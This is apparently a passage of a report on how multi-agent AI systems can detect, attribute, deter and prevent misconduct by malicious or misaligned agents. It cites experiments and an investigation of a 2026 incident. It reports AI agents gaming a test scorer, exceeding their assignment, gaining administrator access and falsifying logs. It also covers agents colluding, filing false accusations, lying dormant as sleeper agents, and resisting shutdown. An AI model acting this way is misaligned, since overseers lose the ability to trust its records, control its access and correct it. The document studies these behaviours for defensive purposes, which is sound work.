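The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games at each group size. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number and mostly ran out of time.

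These failures would leave an investigator almost no usable evidence. The rules let an agent change its proposal every round, so an agent that does so repeatedly has not contradicted itself. The simulator also prevented malicious agents from equivocating, or sending different messages to different recipients, which is the one kind of attack that reliably produces proof. An agent that stalls the group on purpose also looks much like one that plays the game badly.

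The experiment covered two small models and one malicious strategy, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used their message board to divide up work, although no one had designed a protocol for them. METR found that the agents developed conventions for assigning tasks and stopping one another, but these sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict.

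#### Honest agents also deviate

Classical protocols assume that a correct participant never breaks a rule, but an AI agent that is trying to cooperate may still misread a message or give a wrong answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides Byzantine agents into two kinds. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give unreliable answers, adversarial agents depart from it at will, and other agents cannot tell the two kinds apart.

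Honest mistakes use up part of the fault threshold even when there are no attackers. Suppose a group of 100 agents tolerates 33 faulty agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in a given decision. On average, ten agents will be faulty through mistakes alone, which leaves room for only 23 attackers.

A language model that decides directly what to sign may also lose track of an earlier vote and sign a conflicting one, which would still count as a double vote.

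### Letting ordinary software run the protocol

A designer can avoid many of these mistakes by having the language model write only proposals and assessments. A conventional program then signs and sends them, counts the votes, and never signs two votes in the same round.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, take this approach. In their design, worker agents answer a question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. Ordinary software then does the rest:

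1. A broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same answers and scores, even if a sender tries to distribute conflicting versions.
2. Each evaluator's software combines the scores for each answer by finding their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
3. The software selects the answer with the best combined score and records the answers, scores and signatures on a blockchain.

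The geometric median limits the effect of dishonest scores. When answers are scored on only one criterion, it is the ordinary median. If five honest evaluators give an answer 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 out of 20 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average falls from 16 to 11.4, but the median falls only from 16 to 15. The design needs an honest majority of evaluators and a known limit on message delay.

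The division of labour also means that a group can prove some faults but can only outvote others. Two conflicting sets of scores signed by the same evaluator would prove a fault, but a score of 0 for a good answer would not, because an honest evaluator might have poor judgement. Jo and Park assume that honest agents' errors stay within an expected range, but a signature cannot show whether a particular bad score came from error or malice.

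Lee and colleagues leave more of the work to the models. Each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers, ignores a limited number of those that score worse than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. They compared this with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports about itself. Each test group had four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. When every agent could talk to every other, the average accuracy changed as follows:

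| Test | Self-reported confidence | Agents score their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |

Filtering protected the group from the adversary but barely improved on the agents' first answers. It also produced no evidence that an outsider could use. An agent can ignore a neighbour just because it rates the neighbour's answer poorly, and it may rate that neighbour higher in the next round. Ignoring a neighbour is safer than expelling it over wrong answers, since the weak but honest agents would have been among the first expelled.

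### Identifying agents from logs

When no protocol proof exists, investigators have to work from whatever records the system kept. METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face shows what this can achieve. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had two main sources:

- a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
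- about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded individual agents' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning that the models write out before they act

The agents had not signed their messages with verified keys, and they chose their own names. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

The investigators identified participants by matching messages on the board to the transcript actions that posted them. To test how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and searched for the source of each. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly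 joined it.

The chains of thought provided evidence of motive, which protocol proofs cannot provide. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was automatically scored. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment but wanted to help the other agents. Many tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. This makes the reasoning somewhat more credible, though a model may also act for reasons it does not write down.

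#### What stayed uncertain

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying the record of a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out more careful falsification that it had missed. It also could not rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

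A log like PeerReview's, in which each entry includes a hash that covers all the earlier ones, would have exposed later changes. It would not have caught the false entries, because the agents had interfered with the commands before the transcript recorded them. Only a recorder that the agents cannot reach can prevent such false entries.

The investigation also tested, on a large scale, whether AI models can attribute conduct from logs. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. These AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one draft and, in another case, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and so understated its deception. About 5% of the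 agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysts had deliberately misled it, though it found no specific case of this. People could not have read the material in the time available, so the realistic alternative to using AI was a much narrower investigation.

Outsiders cannot verify these findings the way they could verify two conflicting signatures, so they have to trust both METR and OpenAI. METR's access depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which supplied the records, set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the published report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

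Knowing which agents took part does not establish who was at fault. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, and they may have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. Almost all of the roughly 700 attackers were copies of a single internal research model. OpenAI deactivated that model after the incident, which stopped every copy, including those that had never found the board.

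## Whether penalties and exclusion deter misaligned AI agents

When OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, every copy stopped, regardless of its aims. A fine would have stopped the agents only if their aims gave them a reason to avoid paying it. This difference matters most for misaligned agents, whose aims differ from those their developer or operator intended.

Suppose the car dealer's agent has signed a sale with a discount above the published limit. The marketplace where it trades could take part of its deposit, which is a deterrent if the prospect of losing money keeps this agent, or others like it, from breaking the rule. The marketplace could instead exclude the agent by cancelling its key. Exclusion works even on an agent that financial penalties don't deter, but only after an offence, and only until the agent returns under a new name or another copy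 takes its place. Or the marketplace could prevent such sales by running a program that refuses every contract with a discount above the limit. Prevention doesn't require anyone to find a culprit, but it covers only rules that a program can check.

### The deterrence condition for an AI agent

A penalty deters misbehavior when the probability of punishment (p) times the loss (L) exceeds the gain from misbehaving (G). For a blockchain participant, the deposit gives L a numerical value. For an AI agent, L and G depend on what the agent is trying to achieve, and p is the agent's own estimate, which may be far from the true probability.

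An AI agent may own nothing that a penalty could take. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. They have too little reason to be careful, because they can lose only what they own. Suppose an agent has a $10,000 deposit and a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $1 million. Halving that chance would save those people $50,000 on average, so a precaution that does this for $20,000 is worth taking. But it would save the agent only $500 on average, or 5% of its deposit.

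A larger deposit deters an agent only if the agent cares about losing it. The money usually belongs to the operator, and an agent that finishes one task and stops has no later use for it. A threat to shut the agent down works only if the agent prefers to keep running. Developers have good reason not to encourage that preference, because it would also give the agent a reason to resist being shut down for correction or replacement.

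An agent may also expect to escape punishment, for instance because it believes it can falsify its records. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being punished, a $100,000 deposit deters it only from offences worth less than $1,000 to it.

A single gain may also outweigh any later loss. Even certain confiscation of $100,000 does not deter an agent that stands to gain $1 million. If success would give the agent control over whoever imposes the penalty, the probability of a penalty, p, falls to zero, as it does for a large enough coalition of blockchain participants.

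### Penalties in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested deterrence and prevention on AI agents in four studies with 79 runs. They built CoordX World, a simulated town in which ten agents talk, work and vote. Four of the agents' 39 tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The town imitates Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population running xAI's Grok model became extremely violent. The researchers used a Grok model for all the agents because they wanted the hardest case.

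CoordX is a protocol for keeping a shared record without a central server. Each action is a signed entry, and every party can check for itself whether the entry follows the agreed rules.

The first study compared three versions of the town, with three runs of each. Without enforcement, agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. When they had to sign every action but nobody used the signatures, the average was 8.7, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. When software blocked all four crime tools, agents attempted 87 crimes but committed none. In other runs, the software allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, so a preventive rule also has to cover likely substitutes.

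The second study introduced penalties and made crime more rewarding. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. In one version of the town, the chance of proving a report matched the share of such crimes that lead to legal action in New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In another, the offender's own signed entry always proved the crime. Agents seldom walked to the station to report crimes, so the third study let them report from anywhere. The table shows the total number of crimes in five runs of each version.

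| | No enforcement | Penalties, uncertain proof | Penalties, signed proof | Crimes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only at the station: all crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 | 0 |
| Reports only at the station: crimes by nine of the ten agents | 39 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Reports from anywhere: all crimes | – | 154 | 118 | – |
| Reports from anywhere: crimes by the same nine agents | – | 28 | 11 | – |
| Reports from anywhere: share proven | – | 42% (21 of 50) | 92% (36 of 39) | – |

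The profile of the tenth agent, Anchor, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Anchor committed about 90% of the crimes in the second study and 86% in the third, where it also received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Only eight penalties were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came just before a run ended. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them.

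Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the lower crime total with signed proof to the nine agents other than Anchor, but in their figures Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107. Crimes by the other nine fell by 61%, compared with 15% for Anchor, but runs under identical rules varied so much that either change could be due to chance. The agents' instructions also differed. With signed proof, the agents read that a reported crime "is always proven", and this statement may have deterred them rather than the proof itself.

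Penalties may deter agents that have little reason to offend but have almost no effect on a determined offender. The figures are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because the evidence on determined offenders comes from a single agent with an unusual profile.

#### Why offending still paid

An act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its pay for work. If a report of the act was proven, the offender lost 210 points. The penalty could therefore deter an agent seeking points only if the chance of punishment exceeded 80/210, or 38%.

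Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes. With signed proof, the expected loss from a crime was 0.33 × 210, or 69 points. With uncertain proof, it was 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or 34 points. Signed proof doubled the expected loss, but so many crimes went unreported that the loss was still less than the 80 points gained from a crime.

| To make intimidation unprofitable | Uncertain proof | Signed proof |
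|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes reported, with the same penalty | Above 78% | Above 38% |
| Penalty, with a third of crimes reported | Above 499 points | Above 242 points |

A larger penalty might still have failed to deter Anchor. It had been instructed in its profile to seek conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, so punishment may have added to its gain. Influence points may not have mattered much to the other agents either. When the researchers switched off their effects, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

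Expelling Anchor after its first conviction would probably have prevented most of the crimes, but none of the studies tested automatic expulsion.

#### When the judge is dishonest

In the first three studies, an honest program enforced the rules and judged every report. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, A, B and C, with Anchor in C. In one version, C hosted the platform, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged reports. In the other version, every organisation kept its own copy of the signed record. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if organisations other than the accused agent's confirmed it.

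Both versions prevented all crime while C was honest. The researchers then programmed C to cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against the other organisations' agents:

| | C hosts the platform and cheats | Shared record, C attempts the same cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 71 | 0 |
| Genuine complaints upheld | 0 of 42 | – |
| False reports upheld | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

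The agents did not defend themselves against the dishonest host. A's and B's agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host upheld none. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents.

The shared record protected A and B because they could check the evidence themselves, but it also gives each organisation a veto over the others' actions. C did not use its veto, so the experiment did not test whether a hostile member could bring the town to a standstill.

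Prevention succeeded largely by design, because the software blocked the tools needed to commit crimes and the agents had no way to attack the software. Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its system of rules, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

### Experiments in which penalties worked

Fines did change behaviour in a simulated market that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe. Two AI-run firms sell the same two products and decide how much of each to make. They can raise their profits if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules:

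| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A written ban in the firms' instructions | 44.4% |
| Automatic monitoring, with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations. The system issued 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, so exclusion probably explains little of the improvement.

Enforcement also reduced collusion between pairs of firms running Grok-4 Fast. Their average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.20 without rules to 1.53 with enforcement. The failure to deter Anchor therefore does not necessarily mean that Grok models in general ignore penalties, although the two experiments used different versions. The firms were told to maximise profit, which the fines reduced, whereas Anchor was told to create conflict, which the penalties did not discourage.

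Rules are also unusually easy to enforce in this market, because the monitoring program could see every firm's output. The program checked for some of the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds in this way.

#### A fine as a price

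An agent can respond to a fine that someone else would pay. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a fictional company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800, so breaking the rule would save the company $2,400.

Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. Compliance fell to 34% when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which equalled the saving from breaking the rule. It returned to 100% with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, which outweighs the saving if the chance of paying it exceeds one-third. A weak penalty can thus be worse than none, because it puts a price on breaking the rule instead of forbidding it. Other models, including GPT-OSS-120B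 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, always complied with the command despite the small fine.

News of enforcement also increased compliance. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. This rose to 92% with news that another company had paid a fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the differences are large.

Deadlines undid much of this. With the same neutral wording and small fine, an urgent request reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model. Models can still choose to break written rules like these, so the rules do not prevent violations the way withholding a tool does.

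#### Mediators, courts and punishment by other agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a market of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one good but needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 of 200, the researchers added simple programs that cheated on every trade, and by the end these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows how much the honest agents gained.

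| Rules | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator can carry out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut their links to cheats | 1,352 |
| A regulator issues fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A court hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

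Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. The test favours that conclusion because the cheats were programs that always cheated, so penalties could not deter them. But the court and private punishment also did badly in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Honest agents gained 206 with the court and 189 with private punishment, compared with 318 with communication alone. The researchers ran each set of rules only once, and the mediator was part of the simulation and always honest.

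Punishing others uses up some of the punisher's own resources, so each agent would rather leave it to someone else. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a game with seven agents. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and can contribute any number of them to a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents share one pool, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver, so an agent that contributes nothing ends the round with 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed all 20.

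Agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so six tokens took 18 from a free-rider, more than it had gained.

Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed an average of 18.7 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, joined it 28% of the time and contributed an average of 5.4. Even cooperative models seldom punished anyone. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward. Good conduct in these groups is therefore weak evidence that punishment deterred anybody. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

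Agents may also punish badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that some models punished generous contributors more than selfish ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a game about giving in which Claude agents punished sparingly and gained slightly, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. It also covers an experiment in which agents instructed to be bold and vengeful cheated almost universally in two of ten runs, and punished those who tried to punish cheating.

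*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 10,000 people with realistic incomes, education and other characteristics. The simulated people chose crime less often when their profiles described harsher punishment, and much more often when they believed that offenders rarely got into trouble. This shows that models can reproduce how people respond to the threat of punishment, but not that a model responds the same way when it pursues a task of its own, because no model in the simulation stood to lose anything.

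### Exclusion by accusation

Exclusion works whatever the culprit wants, but it can remove the wrong agent if the evidence is poor. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that marketed products, competed as chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Half the agents were misaligned. In one version, the researchers trained the misaligned agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks.

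Agents could report one another for breaking rules, and the simplest system removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, misaligned agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, misaligned agents mostly reported real offenders, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

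Having a small language model check each report helped in all 12 of the researchers' tests. Their most consistent method also tracks each agent's reliability as a reporter and penalizes each false report more than the last. Suppose an agent starts with a score of 2/3, then files three accurate and three false reports. Simple counting lowers its score to 5/9, or 0.56. With a penalty factor of 3, the escalating rule counts the false reports as 3, 6 and 9 instead of 1 each, which lowers the score to 5/24, or 0.21. Reports from an agent with a low score count for little, so it can no longer easily have rivals removed.

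This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 tests. It is useful in cases of misconduct such as misleading advertising, which a signature cannot prove.

### Agents that wait for a decisive moment

Offenders in these experiments broke rules repeatedly, which gave others many chances to catch them. A misaligned agent could instead behave well until it has enough access to achieve its aim in one step. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research on deliberately trained "sleeper agents", whose deceptive behaviour survived safety training and stayed dormant until a trigger appeared.

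Penalties for small offences give such an agent another reason to wait. Its clean record may earn it more access, even though the record shows only that it has not yet had a good enough reason to offend. Proposed responses to this problem include punishing operators, giving agents a stake and relying on prevention.

#### Punishing operators

Operators usually own property, have continuing businesses and can understand a court order. They also choose which model to use and how much access to give it. In Okamoto and colleagues' study, average compliance across different wordings and fines ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. An operator who expects to pay for violations therefore has good reason to test models before choosing one.

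Ruan and Zhang base their system for governing agents on penalties that reach each agent's owner. They argue that owners will then want their agents to behave, and that the agents as a group will serve human interests as long as most owners are reasonable. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would also make an agent that delegates work liable for violations by the agent it hires, though someone at the end of this chain must still have the money to pay.

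Shavell's problem therefore applies again if the operator is a company with few assets. A regulator could require the operator to hold more capital or buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the agent beforehand.

An operator cannot punish or withdraw an agent for a plan the operator has not discovered. Holding the operator liable can still help against an agent that waits to act, because the operator can limit the agent's access without knowing whether it is misaligned. But liability deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the operator and its insurer could pay. It also does little to deter an operator who wants the harm and expects to escape liability.

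#### Giving agents something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue when they are harmed. They compare the present situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If people can switch off an AI system or take whatever it produces, a system whose aims differ from theirs has little to lose by attacking first. People who expect this then have a reason to act first. Repeated trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

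This proposal assumes that a law could change agents' lack of assets. It could also work on an agent whose aims don't match human ones, as long as the agent can use money or contracts to pursue them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market offers some support, since profit-seeking agents did respond when they had profits to lose.

Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a week and values each week's income at 99% of the previous week's. Its present and future earnings are worth $100,000 to it. If it would certainly lose them after betraying its customers, it has no reason to do so for less than that. At a decisive moment, betrayal may gain it more, or let it seize the resources it would otherwise have to trade for. Agents that trade more successfully also tend to get more access, so the gain from betrayal may grow faster than the earnings they would lose, as it does in some cases in Gatta and colleagues'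 model.

Property might also help the agent prepare, since an agent that can buy computing power and hire others may reach a decisive moment sooner than one that owns nothing. The proposal is therefore most persuasive for an agent that expects to gain more from continued cooperation than from any attack, and least persuasive for one that expects an attack to remove the need to cooperate.

#### Preventing harm that nobody can reverse

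Fining or expelling an agent cannot undo some harms, such as the deletion of files that had no backup. Prevention avoids this problem, and it needs no assumption about what the agent values or whether it expects to be caught.

Baxi proposes to limit an agent's permissions according to its audit results. The audits test whether the agent follows constraints, resists false information and changes its position when it should. The lowest result determines the agent's level, so an agent that qualifies for level 4 on two tests and level 1 on the third may act only at level 1. Scores also decay, so the agent must pass again to keep its permissions. If the decay rate is 10% a month, for example, a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.67 after three months.

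Baxi proves that these rules limit the total penalties an agent can owe under its active contracts. The actual damage may be larger, since a contract's penalty need not match the harm that breaking it causes. An agent that recognises an audit could also behave well until it reaches the highest level. The limits at each level would still bind it afterwards, so whoever sets them should assume that a well-behaved agent may be waiting to misbehave.

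Prevention can also reduce how many tasks agents complete. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a security system that limits what untrusted data can make an agent do. Agents using it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without protection. The researchers did not measure what honest agents lost under CoordX, where the rules could block a punch but not a misleading message.

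An agent waiting for a decisive moment may choose an action that nobody thought to forbid, or combine several permitted ones. Designers can make this harder by giving each agent only the access its current task needs. They can also delay irreversible actions and require approval from people, or from systems that run a different model and that the agent cannot control.
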